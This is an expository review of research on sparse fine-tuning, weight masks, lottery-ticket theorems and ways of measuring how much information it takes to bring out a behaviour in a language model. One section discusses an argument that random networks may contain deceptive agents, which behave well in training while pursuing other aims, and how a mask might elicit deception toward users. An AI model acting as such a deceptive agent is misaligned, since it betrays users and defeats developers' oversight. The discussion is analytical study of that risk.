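A small weight change Δ alters the model's answers by a KL divergence of about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. Adewuyi and colleagues assume that F has only r large eigenvalues, so only r independent directions of change affect the answers much. They also assume that each of these directions is spread over many weights. If so, a random subset of the weights can reproduce almost any useful change.

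The estimate of r for the name-sorting task is about 44, but it comes from 150 gradients, one for each training step, which can span at most 150 directions however complicated the model is. The estimate also doesn't explain why training fails where it does. If only 44 directions mattered, a few thousand weights would probably be enough, but performance was already dropping at 49,000 weights. The argument makes it plausible that random subsets work, but it doesn't predict how large they must be.

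The experiments covered only small models, short tasks and 100 to 150 training steps. Adewuyi and colleagues expect the result to hold in larger models, but acknowledge that harder or more varied tasks may need more trainable weights.

### Where changes land and where they have to land

The findings are compatible because Mukherjee's and Zhu's groups observed which weights change when all of them are free to change, while Adewuyi's group tested whether the changes have to occur in particular weights. If ordinary training visibly changes 20% of the weights, it would leave about 80% of a random subset unchanged. Training can evidently use those weights when the usual ones are frozen.

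The choice of weights can still affect how well training works. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train selected weights in a model with 1.5 billion weights. Progress was slowest when they trained only the most principal half of the weights. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen because they were small or not principal, closely followed full training. Adewuyi's much higher learning rates may have helped the random subsets overcome such a disadvantage.

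The choice also affects what a model forgets. In *What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026), supervised fine-tuning taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts while different weights were frozen. Aguilar used a high learning rate to make forgetting likely, and measured the lowest score on three older multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Frozen weights | New facts learned | Lowest score on older tests |
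|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 57.7% |
| None | 98.8% | 26.3% |
| Attention layers | 99.0% | 35.6% |
| Attention layers and a random 35% of feed-forward weights | 99.4% | 42.6% |
| Attention layers and a selected 35% of feed-forward weights | 99.0% | 50.2% |

Aguilar estimated which weights would disturb later calculations most if changed, and froze those. The model learned the new facts equally well in every case, but it kept much more of its earlier ability when Aguilar chose the frozen weights this way. Adewuyi and colleagues suspect that random subsets also cause more forgetting in RLVR, but they did not test this.

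### Two meanings of "subnetwork"

In these training experiments, a subnetwork is the set of weights that training changes, while the rest of the model remains active. A behaviour mask leaves the weights inside the subnetwork unchanged and switches off all the others.

Take the row of weights 0.5, −2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 again, with all inputs at 1, and suppose that training changes only weight 4:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
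|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Weight 4 trained | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Mask that keeps only weight 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mask that removes only weight 4 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Weight 4 is the whole subnetwork in Mukherjee's sense, but knowing its position is useless without its new value. None of the 16 possible masks for this row gives an output of 0.4, but keeping only weight 1 gives 0.5, which is close. A real layer has far more possible masks, which helps explain how Zhao's masks could compete with fine-tuning.

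Training only a random 1% of a model's weights can be enough to teach it mathematics, but a mask that kept only that 1% would destroy the model. Sparse training results are therefore not evidence for persona subnetworks. They also do not suggest that a random mask would produce a chosen persona, because in Adewuyi's experiments the new behaviour came from the training, and the random choice only determined which weights were changed.

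For controlling personality, the trained alternative to a mask is a scalable LoRA addition, like those in *Persona Cartography*. A layer with one addition computes

y = Wx + αB(Ax)

where A and B are small trained tables and α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original model, and two traits can be combined by adding both updates.

A LoRA addition can also be smaller than a mask. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a mask takes 2 megabytes, while A and B at rank 16 together contain 131,072 numbers, which take a quarter of a megabyte in a 16-bit format. As with steering vectors, all personas share W, so a service can still batch requests from different users. However, LoRA requires training A and B, whereas Ye's masks need only a pass over some example texts.

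## Does finding a subnetwork show that the behaviour was already in the weights?

A mask adds no weights to a model and changes none of the weights it keeps. This suggests a simple argument about where the behaviour came from:

1. The masked model shows a behaviour that the full model does not show by default.
2. The mask only removed weights, so it cannot have supplied the behaviour.
3. The behaviour must therefore have been in the model already.

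Ye and colleagues put this conclusion in the title of their paper, *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*. But the second step leaves out the choice of which weights to remove, which can carry a lot of information. Given a page of 3,500 random letters, a person can almost certainly cross out letters to leave any given sentence of 100 letters. The sentence comes from that person's choice of what to cross out, even though every letter was already on the page.

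### Subnetworks of untrained networks

Something similar is possible with neural networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues gave small image networks random weights, never trained those weights, and looked for masks that would make the networks accurate. They made some masks from a trained copy of the network, keeping the weights that ended training large and with the same sign as at the start. They made others by training the mask itself. These were the best results on two tests with ten classes each, where guessing gives 10%:

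| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, mask made from a trained copy | 79.3% | 24.0% |
| Random weights, learned mask | 95.3% | 65.4% |
| Random weights, learned mask, remaining weights scaled up | 97.8% | 76.3% |
| Trained weights, no mask | 97.7% | 78.3% |

A random mask left the untrained network's accuracy on the digits at chance. With a learned mask and some rescaling to make up for the missing weights, it did as well as a trained network.

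Zhou and colleagues explain this by arguing that masking is a kind of training. Their masks tended to remove weights that training would have moved towards zero, so masking changed those weights in the same direction as training. To test this, they froze the pruned weights at their random starting values instead of at zero, and the retrained networks generally did worse. When they zeroed only the pruned weights that had moved towards zero during training, and froze the rest at their starting values, the networks did at least as well as with ordinary pruning.

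*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its method, edge-popup, gives each weight a trainable score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. It uses the same straight-through estimator that Kim and colleagues later used for persona masks. Edge-popup selected 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in a random network, and the resulting subnetwork reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as ResNet-34, an ordinary trained network with 21.8 million weights. Training all 69 million weights gives 78.1%.

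The result depended on how the random weights were chosen. The 73.3% came from a network in which all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random. With weights drawn from a normal distribution, the same method reached 67.95%.

Ramanujan and colleagues offer a counting argument for why good subnetworks exist. If each subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being close enough to a good trained network, the probability that none of S subnetworks is close enough is about (1 − q)^S. A set of 60 weights has 2⁶⁰ masks, or about 10¹⁸, so even if q were one in a trillion, about a million subnetworks would be close enough. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, which they are not, because they share weights. But it fits the finding that accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, since the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Accuracy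 also rose when the random network was made wider while the number of kept weights stayed the same.

### Why good subnetworks must exist

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) gave the first proof of this intuition in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They show that a wide enough random network with twice as many layers as a target network very probably contains a subnetwork whose outputs are within ε of the target's for every input of length at most 1. The target can be any network of ordinary layers with ReLU between them, as long as its weights are not too large. The subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

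The proof approximates the target network's weights one at a time. Finding a random number between −1 and 1 that falls within 0.01 of a desired value takes on the order of 100 draws, so the random network has to be extremely wide.

*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) greatly reduced the required width by adding several random numbers together to approximate each target weight. Suppose the target is 0.15 and the random numbers are 0.61, −0.34, 0.27, −0.83 and 0.48. The closest single number is 0.27, which misses by 0.12, but 0.48 − 0.34 = 0.14 misses by only 0.01. With a sixth number of −0.11, the subset 0.61 − 0.83 + 0.48 − 0.11 gives exactly 0.15. Five numbers have 32 subsets and each extra number doubles that, so the number of random values needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

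Two random layers can carry out this addition. Let an input x reach an output through n hidden neurons. The path through neuron i multiplies x by a random weight aᵢ and then by another random weight bᵢ. Ignoring ReLU, the output is

(b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bₙaₙ)x

and deleting a path removes its term from the sum. The mask's task is to leave a set of terms that adds up to the target weight. ReLU blocks negative values, so the proof uses one group of neurons for positive inputs and another for negative ones. This is why the random network needs two layers for each layer of the target.

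*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to attention. An attention head multiplies one word's activations by a "query" table and another's by a "key" table, then multiplies the two results. Only the product of the two tables affects the outcome, so two random tables can serve as the two random layers. The same holds for the two tables that produce the head's output. No extra layers are needed, and the error does not grow with the length of the text.

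| | Target | Random network that very probably contains a close match |
|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | Ordinary ReLU layers with bounded weights | Twice as many layers, with a width polynomial in the target's size and 1/ε |
| Pensia and colleagues | Ordinary ReLU layers with bounded weights | Twice as many layers, each wider by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the target's size and of 1/ε |
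| Otsuka and colleagues | Attention with H heads, input dimension d and bounded weights | The same number of heads, each with a hidden dimension proportional to d · log(H · d^1.5 / ε) |

These theorems don't show that a random copy of an existing language model contains a good chatbot. They require the random network to be larger than its target. In Llama-3-8B, each attention head has a hidden dimension of 128 for an input dimension of 4,096, so the attention theorem almost certainly doesn't cover a random network of that shape. Otsuka and colleagues extend their result to whole transformers, the design behind current language models, but only to transformers without the normalisation layers that nearly all such models use.

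Experiments suggest that the phenomenon also occurs when the proofs' assumptions don't hold. Otsuka and colleagues used edge-popup on versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights, and kept 30% of the weights. The masked models came close to trained ones at predicting text, particularly after the researchers made the random query and key weights about 2.8 times larger, as their theory suggested.

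The existence of a subnetwork is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Pensia and colleagues prove that a single large enough random network very probably contains close matches for every target network of a given size. In this sense of "contains", a sufficiently large random network would contain subnetworks that act introverted, act extraverted or answer every question wrong.

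### Where the information comes from

Pensia and colleagues also show that their width is close to the minimum for networks with few layers. A network with N weights has at most 2^N masks. To contain a match for every possible target, it needs at least as many masks as there are noticeably different targets. For a target with d² weights and a precision of ε, that takes roughly d² · log(1/ε) weights in the random network. The mask has a one or zero for each of these weights, so it needs about as many ones and zeros as it would take to write down the target's weights.

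In one experiment, researchers trained a network with 397,000 weights to recognise digits. For each weight, they then searched a set of about 21 random numbers for a subset whose sum was close to that weight. The search took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, and the resulting subnetwork kept the original accuracy of 97.19%. Because the search needed the trained weights as its input, the subnetwork only copied an ability that the trained network already had.

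Without a trained target to copy, finding a good mask can be hard. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. In practice, learned masks do well and quick ones do badly. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Scoring*, compared several methods on a random network that had to classify pictures of clothing into ten types. These are the results with about 90% of the weights removed:

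| How the researchers chose the mask | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.9% |
| SNIP, a quick score computed on the random network | 9.5% |
| GraSP, another quick score | 11.3% |
| Edge-popup, which learns the mask | 77.7% |
| Double-scoring, which also learns how much of each layer to remove | 78.0% |

SNIP scores each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, much as Orgad and colleagues did to find the weights behind harmful answers, but it ignores the sign of the product. Its failure here suggests that a random network becomes accurate only when the search itself involves a lot of learning. However, SNIP was designed to find subnetworks that would train well, so other quick scores might still succeed.

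The random-network objection is therefore much more serious for masks learned from thousands of examples than for masks made without training. Zhao and colleagues learned their BERT masks from thousands of labelled examples, and Kim and colleagues used 20,000 examples for each persona. Searches of that kind can make a random network perform a task, so they could also have created part of the behaviour in the language model. Ye and colleagues made each mask from 128 sentences, without training. The same procedure would be very unlikely to make a random network write a sentence, let alone one typical of an introvert.

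It also matters whether the mask removes weights or neurons. Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is no more powerful than training only its output layer. Neither method can efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron, whereas removing individual weights can approximate whole networks. If something similar holds for deeper networks, Kim's neuron masks depend more on what the model had already learned than weight masks found by an equally long search would.

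### Comparing pretrained and random models

One test is to run the same search on a pretrained model and on a randomly initialised one. If the search succeeds only on the pretrained model, it can't have built the ability by itself. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) applies this test to BERT.

Cao and colleagues' work belongs to research on probing, which studies what a model's activations reveal about language. The usual method trains a small classifier to predict something from the activations, such as whether a word is a noun. But the classifier might learn the task on its own, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) notes that a probe could in principle learn a task even from random activations. Cao and colleagues replaced the added classifier with a mask, hoping that a mask would be less able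 to learn the task by itself.

They froze BERT's weights and gave each neuron a trainable number θ. At each training step, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each neuron and calculates

s = sigmoid((log(u / (1 − u)) + θ) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply it does so, and z is the mask value. If s is below 1/12, z is exactly 0 and the neuron is off. If s is above 11/12, z is exactly 1. In between, z changes smoothly, so gradient descent can train θ. A penalty on neurons that are likely to stay on encourages small subnetworks. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies this method to individual weights and rounds each mask value to 0 or 1 after training.

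Cao and colleagues tried three tasks: labelling each word's part of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which (parsing), and finding names. They compared BERT with a version that kept only its learned word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and with a version that was random throughout. The scores are out of 100:

| Task and method | Pretrained BERT | Random except for word embeddings | Fully random |
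|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech, added classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parts of speech, fine-tuning | 95.7 | 86.5 | 84.4 |
| Parsing, mask | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, added classifier | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Parsing, fine-tuning | 89.9 | 79.1 | 74.5 |
| Names, mask | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names, added classifier | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
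| Names, fine-tuning | 93.7 | 81.8 | 70.1 |

In parsing, the mask scored 33 points higher on pretrained BERT than on a version that kept only the pretrained word embeddings and had random layers. With fine-tuning, the gap was only 11 points, because fine-tuning could teach much of the task to the random layers. The mask's success on pretrained BERT is therefore better evidence than fine-tuning's success that pretraining supplied something useful for parsing.

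BERT scored 93.4 on part-of-speech tagging, but random layers on top of the word embeddings scored 87.5. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the word alone is usually enough to predict the tag. The score of 93.4 therefore doesn't prove on its own that BERT's layers had learned grammar.

Cao and colleagues also say that masks are worse than added classifiers at learning a task on a random model, which is desirable in a probe. The evidence is mixed. The mask did much worse at finding names in the fully random model, but the other five comparisons on random models differ by three points or less, and the mask did slightly better in three of them.

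Two further results point to structure in the pretrained model. Parsing and part-of-speech scores stayed high even when the mask could only keep or remove whole weight matrices, which leaves 72 on-or-off choices. The subnetworks of pretrained BERT were also concentrated in particular layers, with the part-of-speech subnetwork lowest and the name-recognition subnetwork highest, while those of the model with random layers were spread evenly. But Cao and colleagues always trained an output layer along with the mask, so none of these results came from the mask alone.

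### Controls for a persona mask

A comparison with random weights would be less informative about personality than it was about parsing. A language model with random weights can't write English, so it would fail any test of personality. Its failure would show that persona masks depend on pretraining, but they might depend only on the model's command of language and not on any stored personality.

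Other controls keep the language ability and change something else:

| Control | What it would rule out | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| The same search on random weights | The search can build the behaviour in any network | Cao and colleagues, on BERT |
| Random masks with the same sparsity | Removing that many weights is enough to cause the change | Orgad, Shapira and Zhang, each with colleagues |
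| Masks made from unrelated text | Any text would produce a mask with the same effect | Kim and colleagues, who tried ordinary answers instead of the persona's |
| An arbitrary behaviour | The search can produce whatever behaviour one asks for | Research on probes, as "control tasks" |
| New inputs of a different kind | The mask only fits the examples used to make it | Ye and colleagues, who made masks from sentences and tested them on a questionnaire |

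In probing, a control task trains the probe on words with random labels. If the probe learns these nearly as well as the real labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence that the model encodes them. For a learned persona mask, the equivalent would be an arbitrary rule that the model is unlikely to have learned in training, such as agreeing whenever a question has an even number of words. If the search found a mask for this rule as easily as for introversion, the introversion mask would not be evidence that the trait was already in the weights.

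One could test Ye's method by shuffling 256 neutral sentences, splitting them into two groups and making a mask from each. The two masks should produce no consistent difference in personality. If the model's answers differed as much between these masks as between the introvert and extravert masks, the questionnaire would be measuring accidental differences between masks.

Testing on new inputs matters because a mask over billions of weights has more than enough capacity to memorise its examples. Ye's questionnaire is a fairly good test of whether a mask has done this. Testing the masks on long conversations as well would be more convincing, since the example sentences and the questionnaire might use similar words for the same traits.

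### What "already there" can mean

People who say that a behaviour was already in the weights could mean at least three different things, and each needs different evidence.

The claim that a behaviour was already in the weights might mean that some subnetwork shows the behaviour. Finding one such mask proves this. But large random networks also contain subnetworks that show an enormous range of behaviours, so the existence of one is almost no evidence of what the model learned.

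A more useful claim is that someone can bring out the behaviour while supplying little information. This claim sharply distinguishes pretrained networks from random ones, which need a mask that more or less specifies the behaviour. Ye's masks look promising by this measure because they come from only 128 sentences, although that many sentences can still contain far more information than a short prompt.

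The strongest claim is that the model has a dedicated mechanism for the behaviour, meaning parts that produce it when the full model runs. This needs evidence like that discussed earlier, such as masks that stay the same when researchers repeat the search. Even a very simple mask isn't enough. Suppose a model leans slightly towards introverted answers but has a part that pushes it towards extraverted ones. Deleting that part would make the model's answers introverted, even though no part was devoted to introversion.

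Deleting weights can even create a structure that wasn't there before. Bebchuk and Shavit studied small networks that had to detect whether all four conditions in any of several groups were true. They could identify useful patterns in the network's connections, such as a neuron that responds positively to all four conditions in a group. In one example, they applied a trained network's mask to its original random weights, keeping 25% of them. Many more of these patterns appeared, and accuracy reached 85.6% before any further training. Each entry in a pattern is a sum over many weights, so removing some of them can turn a useless pattern into a useful one. The mask made these patterns from random weights that were already close to suitable.

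### Do random networks contain deceptive agents?

The ambiguity mattered in a 2021 exchange among AI safety researchers. In the forum post *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski suggested that some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis seem to imply that randomly initialised networks already contain deceptive agents. A deceptive agent, in this sense, behaves well during training but has other aims and would act on them later. The argument runs roughly as follows:

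1. Let T be the training that developers actually use. Imagine another form of training, T′, that teaches the same behaviour on T's examples but harmful behaviour on some others.
2. If T′ would work, then by lottery-ticket reasoning the untrained network already contains the ticket that T′ would find.
3. This ticket does as well on T's examples as a harmless one, so training with T might select it too.

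Readers objected that harmless tickets might greatly outnumber deceptive ones, so that the network as a whole would behave well. They also objected that the ticket might become deceptive only through training with T′.

The second objection is right about winning tickets as Frankle and Carbin defined them, because those have to be trained. Bebchuk and Shavit similarly say that a ticket in their small networks starts as a set of precursors and "not a finished circuit". A network can contain a subnetwork that would become deceptive under some training, even if nothing in the network is deceptive yet.

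Strong lottery tickets fit Demski's claim better. If some network of modest size and bounded weights would behave deceptively, the theorems imply that a sufficiently large random network very probably contains a close copy of it. But the same random network also contains close copies of harmless networks, and picking out the deceptive one would require a mask about as detailed as a description of the deceptive network. Before that mask is applied, the deceptive subnetwork is not active as a separate program, because all the random network's weights contribute to the output together.

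John Wentworth proposed a different version of the hypothesis that year in the post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Wentworth doubted that networks contain ready-made circuits at the start, for example ones that recognise dogs, because they aren't large enough. Instead, the tickets would lie in what mathematicians call the tangent space, which contains the functions one gets by treating the effect of small weight changes as linear:

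f(x, θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δ · ∂f/∂θ

θ₀ is the starting weights and Δ is the change training makes to them. On this view, a deceptive ticket is a possible change to the weights, not part of the untrained network, so it has no effect until training makes that change.

The third step of Demski's argument still holds, because it doesn't really depend on lottery tickets. If two networks behave identically on every training example, developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. Training produces one or the other depending on how easily it reaches each, so the relevant question is how little it takes to bring out the behaviour.

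That question matters more for pretrained models, which are trained on a lot of text about people who lie. If a mask made from a few dozen sentences caused a well-behaved chat model to deceive users in new situations, while random masks and masks made from neutral text did not, that would be much stronger evidence of a latent deceptive behaviour than any theorem about random networks. It would still not show that a mechanism for deception was active in the unmasked model.

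## How much information does it take to bring a behaviour out?

A weak version of the claim that a behaviour was already in the weights is that very little information can bring the behaviour out. Researchers have measured how much is needed by counting examples, trained weights or bits. Much of their work responds to the superficial alignment hypothesis, from the 2023 paper *LIMA*. *LIMA* turned a pretrained model into a good assistant by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. It proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

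The superficial alignment hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "abilities" are vague. Some critics took it to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance, but found that they usually don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a length in bits.

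### The shortest program that does the task

For a task T, such as solving school mathematics problems, and a target score δ, the complexity C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. If the program can also use a model whose weights θ don't count towards the program's length, the complexity becomes C(T_δ | θ). The difference between these two complexities is the information the model contains about the task. According to the hypothesis, many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it.

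Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs that worked and measured those, which gives an upper limit. They built them in three ways:

1. Store a few examples and put them in the prompt.
2. Store a larger set of examples and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Fine-tune the model in advance and store the new weights or a LoRA addition.

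The count includes the Python script but not the standard libraries it uses. The examples are compressed using the model itself. An answer that the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so text the model predicts well takes few bits.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. At least 2,832 of those bits must be the script, leaving at most about 190 bytes for examples. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation.

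The best scores sometimes came only with far longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model, so the program presumably stored a complete set of fine-tuned weights. The minimum is probably much lower, because the training data compress to only about 4 megabytes, and a program that stored them could repeat the fine-tuning and arrive at the same weights.

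Vergara-Browne and colleagues make a similar point about work that compressed the changes from fine-tuning to one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, one bit per weight is still about 100 times the size of the training data. The same reasoning applies to masks.

Post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining) shortened the programs needed. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best mathematics score and 3.1 megabytes to reach its best score for following instructions. In the post-trained version, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes brought almost no further gain.

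This fits the idea that post-training makes existing abilities easier to reach, but the comparison can't establish it. The post-training data included training material for both tests, and SmolLM3's was about 150 gigabytes of text. The program's length doesn't include the model's weights, so it leaves out anything that post-training added to them. A short program for a chat model is therefore evidence that the ability is easy to reach in that model, whichever stage of training it came from.

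Pretraining itself clearly matters. With randomly initialised weights, the best program got Olmo3-7B to 1.1% on mathematics, against 67.6% with pretrained weights.

### Elicitation and teaching

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can already do, and teaching means adding what it lacks. Both can start from the same poor score and end at the same good one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to tell them apart by measuring how much useful information a model takes from its training examples:

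EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer yᵢ to question xᵢ, using the model as it was just before training on that example. The sum runs over all n examples, θ* is the final model, and L_test is the average number of bits needed to encode the answer to a new question using that final model.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends the answers one at a time, compressed using the model's current predictions, and after each one, both train their copies on it. The sum is the total number of bits she sends. The second term is the number of bits she would need to send n new answers using the final model. The difference is the information the model gained from training that helps with new questions.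 If the answers are random, the expected difference is zero, however thoroughly the model memorises them.

Two small cases, adapted from toy models, show how elicitation and teaching differ. In the first, a model can already respond to a request in eight ways, such as giving the answer, describing the problem or rewriting it, and assigns them equal probability. The first example provides the log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information needed to identify which way is wanted, so later examples add no information.

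In the second case, the model has to learn a table with ten unrelated entries, each of which could be any of eight words. Each entry takes 3 bits to specify and gives no information about the others. If the first ten examples each cover a different entry, then after c of them the model has received 3c bits and still needs an average of 3(10 − c)/10 bits for a new question. The EDL is 3c − c · 3(10 − c)/10 = 0.3c².

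| Examples | Choosing a known response: total EDL | Per example | Learning a table: total EDL | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 30 | 3 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.15 | 30 | 1.5 |

In elicitation, the EDL per example falls from the start. In teaching, it rises at first, because each new entry makes the model better at a larger share of new questions, and it falls only once the examples start to repeat. If there were ten entries and each example showed one at random, it would take about 29 examples on average to see them all.

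Donoway and colleagues report that experiments with Llama, Qwen and other models fit this pattern. When they taught a model multiplication first, a task that had looked like teaching looked more like elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the measure responds to what the model already knew, since the researchers changed that knowledge themselves. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability.

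EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons need to hold that method fixed. So far it covers only supervised fine-tuning. Learning the expected answer format can also produce an early fall in EDL per example, even when the ability is new. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer.

### Training a handful of weights

A simpler approach is to count how many weights training needs to change. In 2025, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reported that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Storing 100 16-bit weights takes 200 bytes, and their positions take almost no extra space because a random number generator can reproduce them from a short seed.

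The amount of information needed depends on the task and the training method. In Adewuyi's experiments with reinforcement learning on small models, performance had already dropped sharply at about 49,000 weights. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) reports that updates of less than a kilobyte often come close to full fine-tuning, but only with reinforcement learning on large models.

### One constant vector per layer

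Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, asked whether fine-tuning has to treat different inputs differently. A LoRA addition ΔW adds ΔWz to a layer's output, where z is the layer's input. If μ is the average input, this splits into two parts:

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

LoRA's effect on a model has a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies with the input. A mask's effect splits in the same way. Gröger's group ran the model with only the constant part of LoRA's effect, but nobody seems to have tried this with masks.

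One study trained LoRA additions for 18 language models on 17 tasks, including reasoning, classifying texts and answering questions in medicine and law. The constant part of each addition kept 85% of the improvement on its own and the varying part kept 61%, so neither is necessary for most of the gain. On nine behaviours, such as answering in French or as a pirate, the constant part kept 86%.

They then trained a constant directly. Their "shift adapter" learns one vector for each layer and adds it to the activations at every token, whatever the text. These are the average accuracies over the 17 tasks and 18 models:

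| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.620 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |

For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the vectors contain about 43,000 numbers, or 86 kilobytes in a 16-bit format. The LoRA addition contains 9.2 million, or about 18 megabytes.

The uneven gains suggest that the vector elicits abilities the model already has. Accuracy rose from 51% to 99% on DBpedia, where the task is to assign articles to topics, but only from 51% to 54% on questions from medical entrance exams. A model can quickly pick up which topic labels to use, but a constant vector evidently adds little medical knowledge.

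Gröger and colleagues conclude that the model already has the ability and that the vector only brings it out. For the personas and styles, this is partly true by design, because the same model wrote the training answers when given an instruction such as "answer as a pirate". It could therefore already produce the behaviour when prompted. The experiment shows that a constant vector can replace the instruction.

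### Testing with ciphers and tables

The constant vector might still store new information, since 86 kilobytes can hold a long text. Gröger and colleagues tested this with two arbitrary rules that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One was a cipher that replaced the first letter of the input. The other was a table that assigned an unrelated word to each letter of the alphabet, and the model had to answer with the word for the input's first letter.

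The shift adapter learned both. On larger tables it could hold about 200 entries, and it got fewer right with 500 entries than with 200. A constant vector can therefore teach a model facts, so its success on a task doesn't by itself prove that the model already knew what to do.

The two cases differ in performance on things the training examples didn't cover. The shift adapter, trained on eight examples that covered eight of the 26 letters, answered correctly 28% of the time for those letters and 0.1% for the other 18. Eight examples of a persona or style gave 59% of the improvement that 80 examples gave, measured on instructions that weren't in the training data. For simple operations such as repeating the last word of the input, the figure was 68%.

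Generalising to new inputs does not quite prove elicitation, because a model that has just learned a new general rule would generalise too. However, the shift adapter seems able to store a list but not to build a new calculation. When the right answer depended on the remainder after dividing the number of words by three, the adapter did no better than always giving the most common answer.

The other result comes from OLMo-2-7B, which has public copies from many points in its pretraining. Gröger and colleagues trained early copies to answer in 42 writing systems other than the Latin alphabet, such as Thai, and counted how many each method could produce:

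| Pretraining so far | LoRA | Only LoRA's constant part | Shift adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion tokens | 40–42 | 0 | 7–8 |
| 105 billion tokens | 42 | 37–40 | 38–41 |

The training examples were the same at both points in pretraining. Early on, LoRA could produce nearly all the writing systems, but a constant vector mostly could not. After more pretraining, the constant vector was almost enough. This suggests that a constant vector is a stricter test than LoRA of what a model has already learned, because LoRA can make up for more of what is missing.

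### Examples in a prompt work differently

One might expect examples in a prompt to push the model in the same direction as training on them. Gröger and colleagues put four examples in the prompt, measured how they changed the activations, and again separated the part that was the same for every question. These are the shares of each method's own improvement that the constant part kept:

| | Prompt examples | LoRA |
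|---|---|---|
| Personas and styles | 64% | 87% |
| Simple operations on the input | 46% | 89% |
| Four of the standard tasks | 42% | 83% |

The constant parts of the two methods also pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity close to zero in every layer. The changes they caused became more alike in later layers, which suggests that the model can reach similar answers in different ways. The effect of prompt examples depends more on the question, as expected from Dherin's result that a prompt is equivalent to a different weight change at every token.

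The figure for personas is the least reliable. For the pirate and the grumpy critic, the score measured how closely the wording matched the model's own answers when it was given an explicit instruction. Several models given examples wrote convincing pirate speech but scored lower because they used different words.

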